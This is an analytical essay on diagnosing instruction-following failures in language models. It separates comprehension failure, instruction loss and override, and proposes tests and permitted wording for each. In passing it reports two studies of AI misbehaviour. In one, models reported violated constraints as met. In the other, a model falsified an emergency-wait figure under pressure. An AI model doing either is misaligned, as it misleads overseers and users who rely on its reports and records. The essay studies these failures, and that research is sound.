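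Choosing the right category shows that the model understood the article and the four categories, but not that it understood the format rules, which an override diagnosis would require. Some of Qwen's failures may have a simpler cause, a less explicit instruction. The original prompt and rewording 2 specify that the three terms must be "a list", but rewordings 1 and 3 specify only three "distinct substrings". Qwen did far worse with those last two prompts, and in the failure that the paper prints, it gave three terms without the brackets that make a JSON list. The missing word can't explain Llama-3-8B's results, since that model did badly with rewording 2 and fairly well with rewording 3.

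The paper's measure of "execution agreement" is also easy to misread, because it must include pairs in which both outputs were invalid. Agreement between Qwen's outputs under the original wording and rewording 1 is 16.4 per cent, although only 0.7 per cent of the outputs under rewording 1 were valid. Even valid outputs often broke the rule against text outside the JSON, which was in every wording. No model followed that rule in more than 15.4 per cent of its outputs.

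Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar loss of format in five small models under greedy decoding. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered a variant in conversational prose. About 22 per cent of these responses contained the correct label, and the rest drifted away from the permitted answers. The kind of task predicted the collapse better than the choice of model did. A tester who copies this design has to check that each variant still asks for a bare label, since otherwise a prose answer breaks no instruction.

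The wording of a single prompt can badly distort a result. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, a program could extract the required number from between 94 and 99 per cent of Mistral-7B's responses under three prompt variants, but from only 0.2 per cent under a fourth, a surface paraphrase. Asking for the number as a percentage instead of a decimal raised the rate for that paraphrase substantially. A tester who had used only the paraphrase might have concluded that the model couldn't follow the format at all.

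It is hard to predict which wording will cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases of factual questions that led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer largely overlapped in length and grammatical complexity with those that did not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that equivalent wordings may produce different patterns of attention and activate different associations from training. This is another reason a better result under a new wording doesn't distinguish a comprehension failure from instruction loss.

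Before using a rewording, the tester should have someone check that it keeps the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, had two judges compare each rewritten question with the original. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any criterion. They did not repair rejected rewrites or select rewrites by the answers they produced. They then read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. The accepted rewrites caused no reliable shift in four models' choices, though the researchers caution that other rewordings might. A check like this could have caught the missing word "list".

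### Instructions that go against training

Some benchmarks collect instructions that conflict with what training makes likely. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 of them, half in English and half in Chinese. Examples include writing code without comments, making deliberate spelling mistakes, and giving ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. The researchers attribute failures to "cognitive inertia", the persistence of patterns from training. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, an older benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits, but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval.

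That drop is consistent with training habits interfering with instruction following. But the two benchmarks use different tasks and instructions, so IFEval is no substitute for a set of matched prompts whose instructions don't conflict with those habits.

The results also vary too much to support a general statement that a model is stubborn. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 85.37 per cent on one type of English instruction and 21.72 per cent on another. The paper labels the high score "Code without Comments" and the low one "Counter-Conventional Formatting", the type that covers bullet points, but these labels may be reversed. The paper lists 99 English items for the code type and 41 for the formatting type. Weighted by those counts, the model's eight scores average 47.6 per cent. The published overall score is 40.28 per cent, which matches the weighted average if the two counts are swapped.

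The researchers translated the instructions, so the Chinese and English results can be compared. When told to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did so in 94.62 per cent of Chinese cases but only 58.42 per cent of English ones. Its success in Chinese suggests that the English failures probably weren't caused by a general inability to give wrong answers on purpose. The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are more useful for comparisons like this than for ranking models.

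Farajidizaji and Raina came closer to the four-prompt design by keeping each question fixed and changing only the instruction. They used multiple-choice questions and also tested whether models could give the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Counting only the questions a model could answer under the ordinary instruction doesn't rule out an execution failure. A model that can solve a problem may not be able to solve it and double the answer without writing down any steps, as the prompt required.

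Larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer in 17.73 per cent of the cases it could solve, compared with 5.19 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model.

Wording sometimes had an extreme effect. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to give the opposite sentiment for sentences from financial news, its failure rate averaged 57.29 per cent over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 percentage points. Since a rate can't go below 0 or above 100, the model must have failed less than 7 per cent of the time under one wording and more than 84 per cent under another. Its accuracy under the ordinary instructions hardly changed with wording. A tester who had tried only the worst wording might have concluded that the model had an overwhelming default response, yet it gave the opposite sentiment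 for nearly all of the same sentences under another wording. Farajidizaji and Raina say that their measures show when models fail but not why.

### Ruling out an execution failure

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule, alone and in combinations of up to 12. A program checked compliance with every rule. When a prompt contained only one rule, the models satisfied it 99 per cent of the time if it called for a bulleted list and 42 per cent of the time if it called for palindromic sentences. No second instruction competed with the palindrome rule, so those failures are more likely to reflect a lack of skill.

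The habit of writing ordinary sentences may compete with any request for a palindrome, so a tester can look at the failed outputs to see whether the model tried. Vasileva gives partial scores for this purpose and interprets a high partial score with a low pass rate as a sign that the model understood the rule but couldn't keep to it. For example, if the target is 50 words, a text of 48 fails but scores about 0.96. Such a score is evidence of an attempt only if outputs from the version without the instruction score much lower, because the model might write about 48 words anyway.

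The ability control must also be as demanding as the failing prompt. Over all combinations, the pass rate was 67 per cent for bulleted lists and 14 per cent for palindromic sentences. If the bridge prompt also asks for locations, repair dates and a limit of forty words, a model that passes a control with only the one-sentence rule may still be unable to meet all these requirements at once.

The tester also needs to check that a reply without bullets is complete. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) added a ban on commas, the word "the" or bullet points to 80 standard questions. A judging model rated Qwen-2.5-7B's answers 40.5 per cent less comprehensive under these bans, and Llama-3.1-8B's 17.2 per cent less. A model could pass the bridge test with a single sentence that mentions one defect and leaves out four. The tester should count such a reply as a failure of the ability control.

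In long tasks, a single mistake can look like many broken rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to make many replacements in each text. In 995 of 2,958 requests, the model skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early. The scoring then counted every later replacement as wrong, whatever the rule, because the lines were out of place. A tester who counts broken rules rather than failed answers could wrongly conclude that the model ignored many instructions.

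### What two rates reveal about their overlap

Suppose a tester knows that the model understands the rule in 95 per cent of runs and breaks it in 30 per cent, but doesn't know which runs are which. In how many of the failed runs did the model understand the rule?

Let u be the share of runs in which the model understood the instruction, f the share in which it failed to follow it, and b the share in which it did both. The overlap b can't be larger than either u or f. The runs in which it understood, failed or did both make up u + f − b, which can't be more than 1. Therefore

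max(0, u + f − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(u, f).

If the model understood the instruction in 95 per cent of runs (u = 0.95) and failed to follow it in 30 per cent (f = 0.30), then b, the share of runs in which it understood and still failed, lies between 0.25 and 0.30. Misunderstanding can account for at most 5 of the 30 percentage points of failure, so the model understood the instruction in at least 0.25/0.30 = 83 per cent of its failures. If u is 0.70 and f is still 0.30, b lies between 0 and 0.30, so the model may have understood the instruction in anywhere from none to all of its failures.

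When the lower limit is above zero, the guaranteed share of failures with understanding is

1 − (1 − u)/f.

This guarantee weakens as failures get rarer. If a model breaks a rule in only 2 per cent of runs, a comprehension rate of 95 per cent doesn't guarantee that it understood the rule in any of them. The comprehension rate would have to be about 99.7 per cent to guarantee understanding in 83 per cent of failures again. Small errors in measuring the comprehension rate also matter. If the true rate is 90 per cent instead of 95 and the model fails in 30 per cent of runs, the guaranteed share falls from 83 to 67 per cent.

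The argument depends on u being the rate of understanding in the failing context, which a separate query doesn't measure. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the model understood the instruction in only half of the failing runs but usually restated it correctly in a new chat. If 30 per cent of runs fail and the model understands the instruction in all the others, a separate query would succeed 96.8 per cent of the time. Using that figure for u would suggest that the model understood the instruction in at least 89 per cent of the failures, when the true share is 50 per cent.

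A tester also cannot assume that a model applies a concept the same way every time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested whether 10 frontier models applied 491 concepts the same way when producing an output and when later evaluating it, and found that consistency varied substantially.

A same-context question gives a better estimate of u, though it may still be too high because the question helps the model find the rule. It also lets the tester pair the results. In the earlier example, the model wrote lists for 25 of the 40 inspection reports. Suppose it names the rule correctly for 38 of the 40 when asked below the full input. The limits then put the number of lists with a correct answer between 23 and 25. The tester can get the exact number by checking whether the model wrote lists for the two reports with wrong answers.

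Without paired results, multiplying the rates (0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285) gives the overlap only if understanding the rule has nothing to do with following it, and whether it does is the question here. Multiplication can also be badly wrong when the rates pool different models or prompts. In Vasileva's tests with eight rules at once, the models satisfied each rule about 41 per cent of the time. Multiplying eight such rates predicts that they would satisfy all eight in less than 0.1 per cent of cases, but they did so in 5.7 per cent, because the average combined strong models, which often satisfied all eight, with weak ones that almost never did.

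Even a guaranteed 83 per cent would not be a rate of overrides, because it excludes only comprehension failures.

### From the model to one run

There is a reasonable case for stopping at rates. A team deciding whether to move a rule, reword it or retrain the model needs to know what usually happens, and may not need to know what caused one past list. If the model breaks the rule in every wording when lists are present, follows it in almost every twin and passes the ability control, it would be a strange coincidence if the original run had failed for a different reason. Requiring activations for any diagnosis would also prevent most users of closed models from making one.

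The objection to comparing rates is that a rate can stay the same while individual results change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Rewording the questions changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because gains on some items roughly cancelled losses on others. Similarly, a model could write lists for 70 per cent of inspection reports under each of two wordings, but the two sets of reports could differ.

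Failures that look alike may also arise differently inside the network. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a counting instruction in five wordings. The correct answer was 10. The model answered 14 under the original wording, 8 under two others, and 10 under the remaining two. Just before a late layer, its internal state pointed to 10 under the original wording and under one wording that produced 10, but to 8 under the other wording that produced 10. The study therefore reports the results for each wording separately instead of proposing a single mechanism.

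Repeating one failing prompt gives narrower evidence than testing many prompts, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. In Vasileva's tests, allowing five attempts raised the rate of complete success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, when it should have risen by 51 to 54 if the attempts were independent. A hundred runs on one inspection report are therefore good evidence about how the model handles that report, but a general claim about the model requires tests on many reports.

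Such a claim might read, "Across 40 reports and six checked wordings, the model wrote lists in 70 per cent of runs with the rule and 95 per cent without it. It complied in 93 per cent of runs on the twins and 98 per cent on the ability control. Lists in the input make this model more likely to break the rule. We don't know whether the lists outweigh the rule or prevent the model from retrieving it."

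A rate measured across many runs may not apply to the original run. Suppose better evidence showed that 83 per cent of such failures were overrides. If nothing distinguished the original run from the others, 83 per cent would be a fair estimate of the chance that its failure was an override. But if its inspection report was the only one of the forty that contained a form for the inspectors' replies, the rate would come mostly from runs in which the model couldn't have mistaken the opening line for a note on that form. The tester would need to run more reports with such a form before relying on the rate for the original run.

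## A failure diagnosed from start to finish

To explain particular failures as well as count them, a team can run the tests on the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. The counts in this example are invented. Each of 100 prompts combines a different bridge inspection report with its own wording of the rule that the answer must be one sentence without bullet points. The model is a reasoning model with open weights, and the team has its raw traces. The team runs each prompt once, and 40 of the answers are lists.

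The team starts by reading the 40 answers, which takes almost no effort. All are tidy lists, and none looks like a failed attempt at a sentence. An execution failure is therefore unlikely, because attempts usually leave signs. In a case that Vasileva describes, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised a palindromic text and still miscounted by one word in two pairs out of three. Comprehension failure, instruction loss and override all remain possible explanations for the lists.

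### The cheap tests

For each failing prompt, the team pastes only the rule into a new chat and asks a question that requires applying it. The model answers correctly for 39 of the 40. The exception is "Confine your reply to a single period", where "period" is an old word for a sentence. The model takes this as a limit on the dates it may discuss, so a comprehension failure is the likely explanation for that prompt. For the other 39, a lasting gap in the model's vocabulary is now unlikely, but the result doesn't change the relative likelihoods of a misreading caused by the report, an instruction loss and an override. The team can conclude that the model can interpret 39 of the 40 wordings when they appear alone.

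The model also interprets 59 of the 60 wordings that it obeyed, so this test can't explain why it broke the others.

Next, the team adds an open question about the reply's format below each full input. The model names the rule for 37 of the 40 prompts. It gets the "single period" prompt and two others wrong. In one of those two, the report contains a form for the inspectors' replies, and the model says that the rule applies to the form. When the team deletes the rule and repeats the test, the model names it for only one prompt. It is now unlikely that the report reliably makes the model misread the rule in the 37 prompts it got right. The team can say that the model can recover the rule from the full input in 37 of 40 cases when asked.

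The traces are the first evidence from the failing runs themselves. In 15 of them, the model states the rule correctly before it writes the list, which makes an instruction loss unlikely. The failure could still come from an override, a statement that had no effect on the answer, or a failure to notice that the list would break the rule. For these runs, the team can write: "The model stated the rule correctly in its reasoning and then broke it. We don't know whether the statement affected the answer."

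The other 25 traces never mention the rule, but this is almost no evidence about whether the model had lost it. Compliant traces mention the rule about as often as failing ones do, in 24 of 60 cases (40 per cent) compared with 37.5 per cent.

The two restatement tests don't help explain the silent runs either. In a new chat, the model should restate the rule equally well whether it had lost the rule in the failing run or something had outweighed it. For the same-context question, the invented rates given earlier were 97 per cent correct after an instruction loss and 99 per cent after an override. The team should therefore expect 24.25 correct answers if all 25 silent runs were losses, and 24.75 if all were overrides. That difference of half a case is too small for any count, including the actual 23, to separate the two explanations with any confidence.

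Finally, the team writes a no-conflict twin for each failing prompt. The model follows the rule in 36 of the 40 twins. When the team deletes the rule from them, only two answers are single sentences, so the rule affects the model's behaviour in the twins.

| Result | Rule in the trace (15 runs) | Silent trace (25 runs) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in a separate query | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Correct below the full input | 14 | 23 | 37 |
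| Twin obeyed | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| All three | 13 | 21 | 34 |

The twins are as long as the originals, so length alone is now a poor explanation for most of the failures. An execution failure is also less likely, provided that the sentence is as hard to write for the twins as for the originals. Something other than the lists may be responsible for the four twins on which the model still broke the rule. The team can conclude that lists in the report make this model more likely to break the rule.

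The twins don't show that the silent runs were also overrides. The model obeyed the twins of the silent runs almost as often as those of the 15 runs that mention the rule. If the four disobeyed twins had fallen at random among the 40 prompts, at most one would have belonged to those 15 runs about 52 per cent of the time, so the twins give no reason to think that the two groups differ. But they don't show a common cause either, because an obeyed twin fits an instruction loss as well as an override. *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of models that drive according to written instructions, likewise warns that uneven compliance alone does not identify the internal cause.

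### The silent runs

The team now has 21 silent runs that passed every test and that it cannot classify from the model's behavior alone. It trains a probe to distinguish a ban on bullet points from a request for them, and applies it at the last token before the answer, which in a reasoning model comes after the trace. The probe detects a ban in 18 of the 21 runs, and in only two of 21 comparison runs where the rule required bullets. Information about the rule was therefore usually present in the model's activations, but it may not have affected the answer.

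To test for an effect, the team patches in activations from a run without the rule at a layer before the last few. A neutral mention of bullet points serves as the control. The team then weakens the late feed-forward networks. If the failure was an override, the patch should make a bullet mark more probable, and weakening the networks should make the model write a sentence only when the rule is present.

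Both predictions hold in nine of the 21 runs. In another eight, removing the rule's contribution changes nothing, although the probe had detected the ban in six of them. In those six, the model represented the rule but either did not retrieve it or did not use it when it produced its output, which fits an instruction loss. In the remaining four runs, the patch makes a bullet mark more probable, but weakening the networks produces broken text, so the team can say only that the rule had some effect.

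During these tests, the team has to either keep the original trace or generate a new one. If it keeps the original, it measures only the rule's effect on the final step. A rule can also shape a trace that never mentions it, for instance by keeping the model from drafting a list. Generating a new trace captures such effects, but the team is then studying a new run. A report should state which method the team used, because an effect may appear under one and not the other.

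If the team had classified all 39 failures with correct restatements as overrides after the first test, it would have been wrong about at least eight. The team would need to apply the same causal tests to the 15 runs with the rule in the trace before it could say how many of those were overrides.

### What each result permits a report to say

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026), a philosophical paper on agents that keep beliefs they judge unjustified, distinguishes three things that are easily confused. A system contains information if someone examining its internal states could recover it. It uses the information if the information shapes which conclusions the system reaches and keeps. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgments about those conclusions. None of the three guarantees the others. When the information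 is an instruction, a probe tests whether the model contains it, a causal test shows whether the model uses it, and a restatement tests something close to whether it is available to the model's self-assessment.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match wording to evidence in a similar way in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). In their refusal example, a successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. They assigned 186 claims from 50 papers to levels of causal strength, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Some of these claims may seem too strong only because of conventional wording, since they were judged partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers don't always mean causally.

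The table does the same for broken instructions. Each row assumes that the tester has run the controls for that test.

| Pattern of evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Correct in a separate query, nothing else tested | "The model can state this rule." |
| Correct below the full input, but not when the rule is deleted | "The model can recover the rule from this input when asked." |
| Correct in a separate query, wrong below the full input | "The surrounding text interferes with recovering the rule. We suspect a misreading or an instruction loss." |
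| Correct restatement, but the trace misstates the rule | "The model can interpret the rule but appears to have misread it in this run." |
| Correct trace, but a failed restatement | "The model stated the rule correctly in this run. It failed to restate it when asked." |
| Silent trace, though compliant traces usually mention the rule | "We suspect an instruction loss." |
| Silent trace, and compliant traces are often silent too | "The trace does not show whether the model used the rule." |
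| Rule broken in the failing prompt, obeyed in the twin | "The removed feature makes this model more likely to break the rule." |
| Visible attempts that miss the target, with no competing response | "The model tried to follow the rule and could not." |
| A probe detects the rule when the answer begins | "Information about the rule was present at that point." |
| A probe detects the rule, but removing its contribution changes nothing | "Information about the rule was present but had no measurable effect. We suspect an instruction loss." |
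| Removing the rule's contribution makes the violation more probable | "The rule reduced the chance of the violation in this run." |
| The same, and weakening the competitor restores compliance only when the rule is there | "In this run the rule was represented and outweighed." |

Once in the example, the model wrote "one sentence, no bullets" in its reasoning but couldn't state the rule when asked for it below the full input. The reasoning trace deserves more weight than the failed restatement, because it comes from the run in which the model broke the rule. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* argues that when a model answers a question about language wrongly, it may have the information but be unable to access it in response to that prompt. The tester should reword the question and ask again before concluding anything from the failed restatement.

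The opposite case is easier to misjudge. If the model wrote in the failing run's trace that the rule is meant for the inspectors, it misread the rule in that run, even if it restates the rule perfectly in many new chats.

A model may also restate a rule correctly and then report that it has followed it when it hasn't. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models revise research proposals over six turns while a user kept asking for more novelty and more components. The final answers had to include a checklist of the original constraints. In the runs from five commercial models, a judging model considered 229 of the listed constraints stretched or violated, but the models had marked 223 of those as met. This could mean that the models didn't recognise their own violations, which wouldn't be an override. But they never marked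 any constraint as broken, so they may have marked constraints as met without checking them. The evidence supports only the claim that the models restated the constraints correctly and reported violations as compliance.

### How much evidence "override" requires

People who use the word, or make a similar claim in other words, rely on quite different kinds of evidence. Three standards are possible.

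**Evidence from the failing run.** Jang and colleagues count a trace as evidence that the model understood the altered conditions if its opening reflects them. The best argument for this standard is that an override happens in a particular run, and the trace comes from that run. Reading the trace also requires no access to the weights. In the bridge example, the 15 runs that mention the rule would meet this standard, while the 25 that don't mention it would not.

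A weakness of this standard is that a correct statement may have played no part in the answer. The standard can also cover quite different failures. Jang and colleagues sort the faulty reasoning into three patterns. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting the question, which may be a comprehension failure. In "input distrust", it reasons as if the user had made an error. In "partial instruction attention", it focuses on only some of the instructions, which is closer to an instruction loss. Kariyappa and Suh use traces more cautiously, as "diagnostic evidence rather than as an infallible record of latent computation". Where traces weren't available, they could report only how often the model failed. The standard would also make a model seem to have fewer overrides if it wrote less in its traces, even if nothing else about it had changed.

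**Reliable understanding across matched contexts.** We usually judge whether a person understands a rule by how they apply it across similar situations, and it seems reasonable to judge a model the same way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) stresses that the conditions compared must be well matched, because irrelevant demands can hide an ability that a model has, and shallow shortcuts can make it appear to have one it lacks. This standard also works for closed models and for runs whose traces don't mention the rule. Wu and colleagues used an early form of it when they checked whether a group of models understood an altered rule before interpreting their failures under it.

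*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies it much more thoroughly to moral choices. The study has 248 scenarios, each in two versions with the same facts and options and nearly the same length. In one version, a model judges what a character should do, and in the other it acts as that character. For example, Dana works at a hospital that will get a bonus if the average emergency wait is below 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Without the bonus and the threat to Dana's job, it no longer entered 29 in most runs. Across the scenarios that passed the screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than in versions without the pressure.

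Reblitz-Richardson describes this as a model acting against its own moral judgment. The pressure changed what the model did. The model reasoned in writing before it judged, but when it acted, it had to answer immediately with a single letter, so it may never have formed the judgment in those runs. When the model reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgments. This would happen if the judgment had been missing, but also if reasoning had strengthened a judgment that was already there.

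The test behind Kruthof's term "knows-but-violates" matches the conditions of the original task more closely, because the models had the full conversation in context when they restated the constraints. Their restatements were 97.3 per cent accurate, and Kruthof concludes that forgetting doesn't explain the violations. But the term implies more than the test shows because, as Kruthof adds, the question measures whether the constraints are available when someone asks, not how much weight they had while the model was writing.

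Judging failures by a model's usual reliability has a more general problem. Agolli points out that a self-assessment can be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases where it conflicts with the agent's conclusions, because the conflict selects those cases. Failing runs are selected in a similar way, so a model that nearly always understands a rule may still have misread it in many of the runs where it broke the rule. In the bridge example, 34 failures meet the standard of usual reliability, including the eight that the causal tests later classed as likely instruction losses.

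A researcher shouldn't say that something outweighed the rule without a causal test. That is a causal claim, and only a test that weakens the competitor can check it. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss overrides, but this standard follows from their rule that evidence for a causal claim of one strength doesn't justify a stronger one. They would also want evidence about the particular run, because an average effect over many prompts doesn't establish what would have happened in one run. Such evidence is easier to get for a language model than in most sciences, because a researcher can repeat the same forward pass with a single change, though the answer still depends on what else the researcher holds fixed.

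Almost no one except the provider can run these tests on a closed model. Customers can compare rates across prompts, but they could never establish that a failure was an override. Even with open weights, the tests take expertise and time, and some runs will give no clear result, like the four that ended in broken text.

The causal standard is still the best one for using the word "override" without qualification, because the other standards don't rule out instruction loss. Requiring it is less restrictive than it may seem. A user of a closed model can write "suspected override" and describe the evidence, and can still choose a repair by testing which prompt change lowers the failure rate.

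### A checklist for someone else's claim

1. Did the model really break the instruction? In Kruthof's study, GPT-5.4's "knows-but-violates" rate was 7.9 per cent according to one judging model and 42.1 per cent according to another.
2. Does any of the evidence come from the failing run, or only from new queries?
3. Did the tester repeat the restatement test with the rule deleted or replaced?
4. Did the tester match restatements and failures prompt by prompt, or only compare two overall rates?
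5. If the claim cites a trace, is it the raw text, and how often do compliant traces mention the rule?
6. Would an instruction loss have produced the same results?
7. Did the rule make the violation less likely in the failing context, by more than a neutral mention of the same words did?
8. When the tester weakened the competing influence, did the model comply only with the rule in the prompt?

A claim that fails the last two questions may still be right, but its author should call the override suspected.
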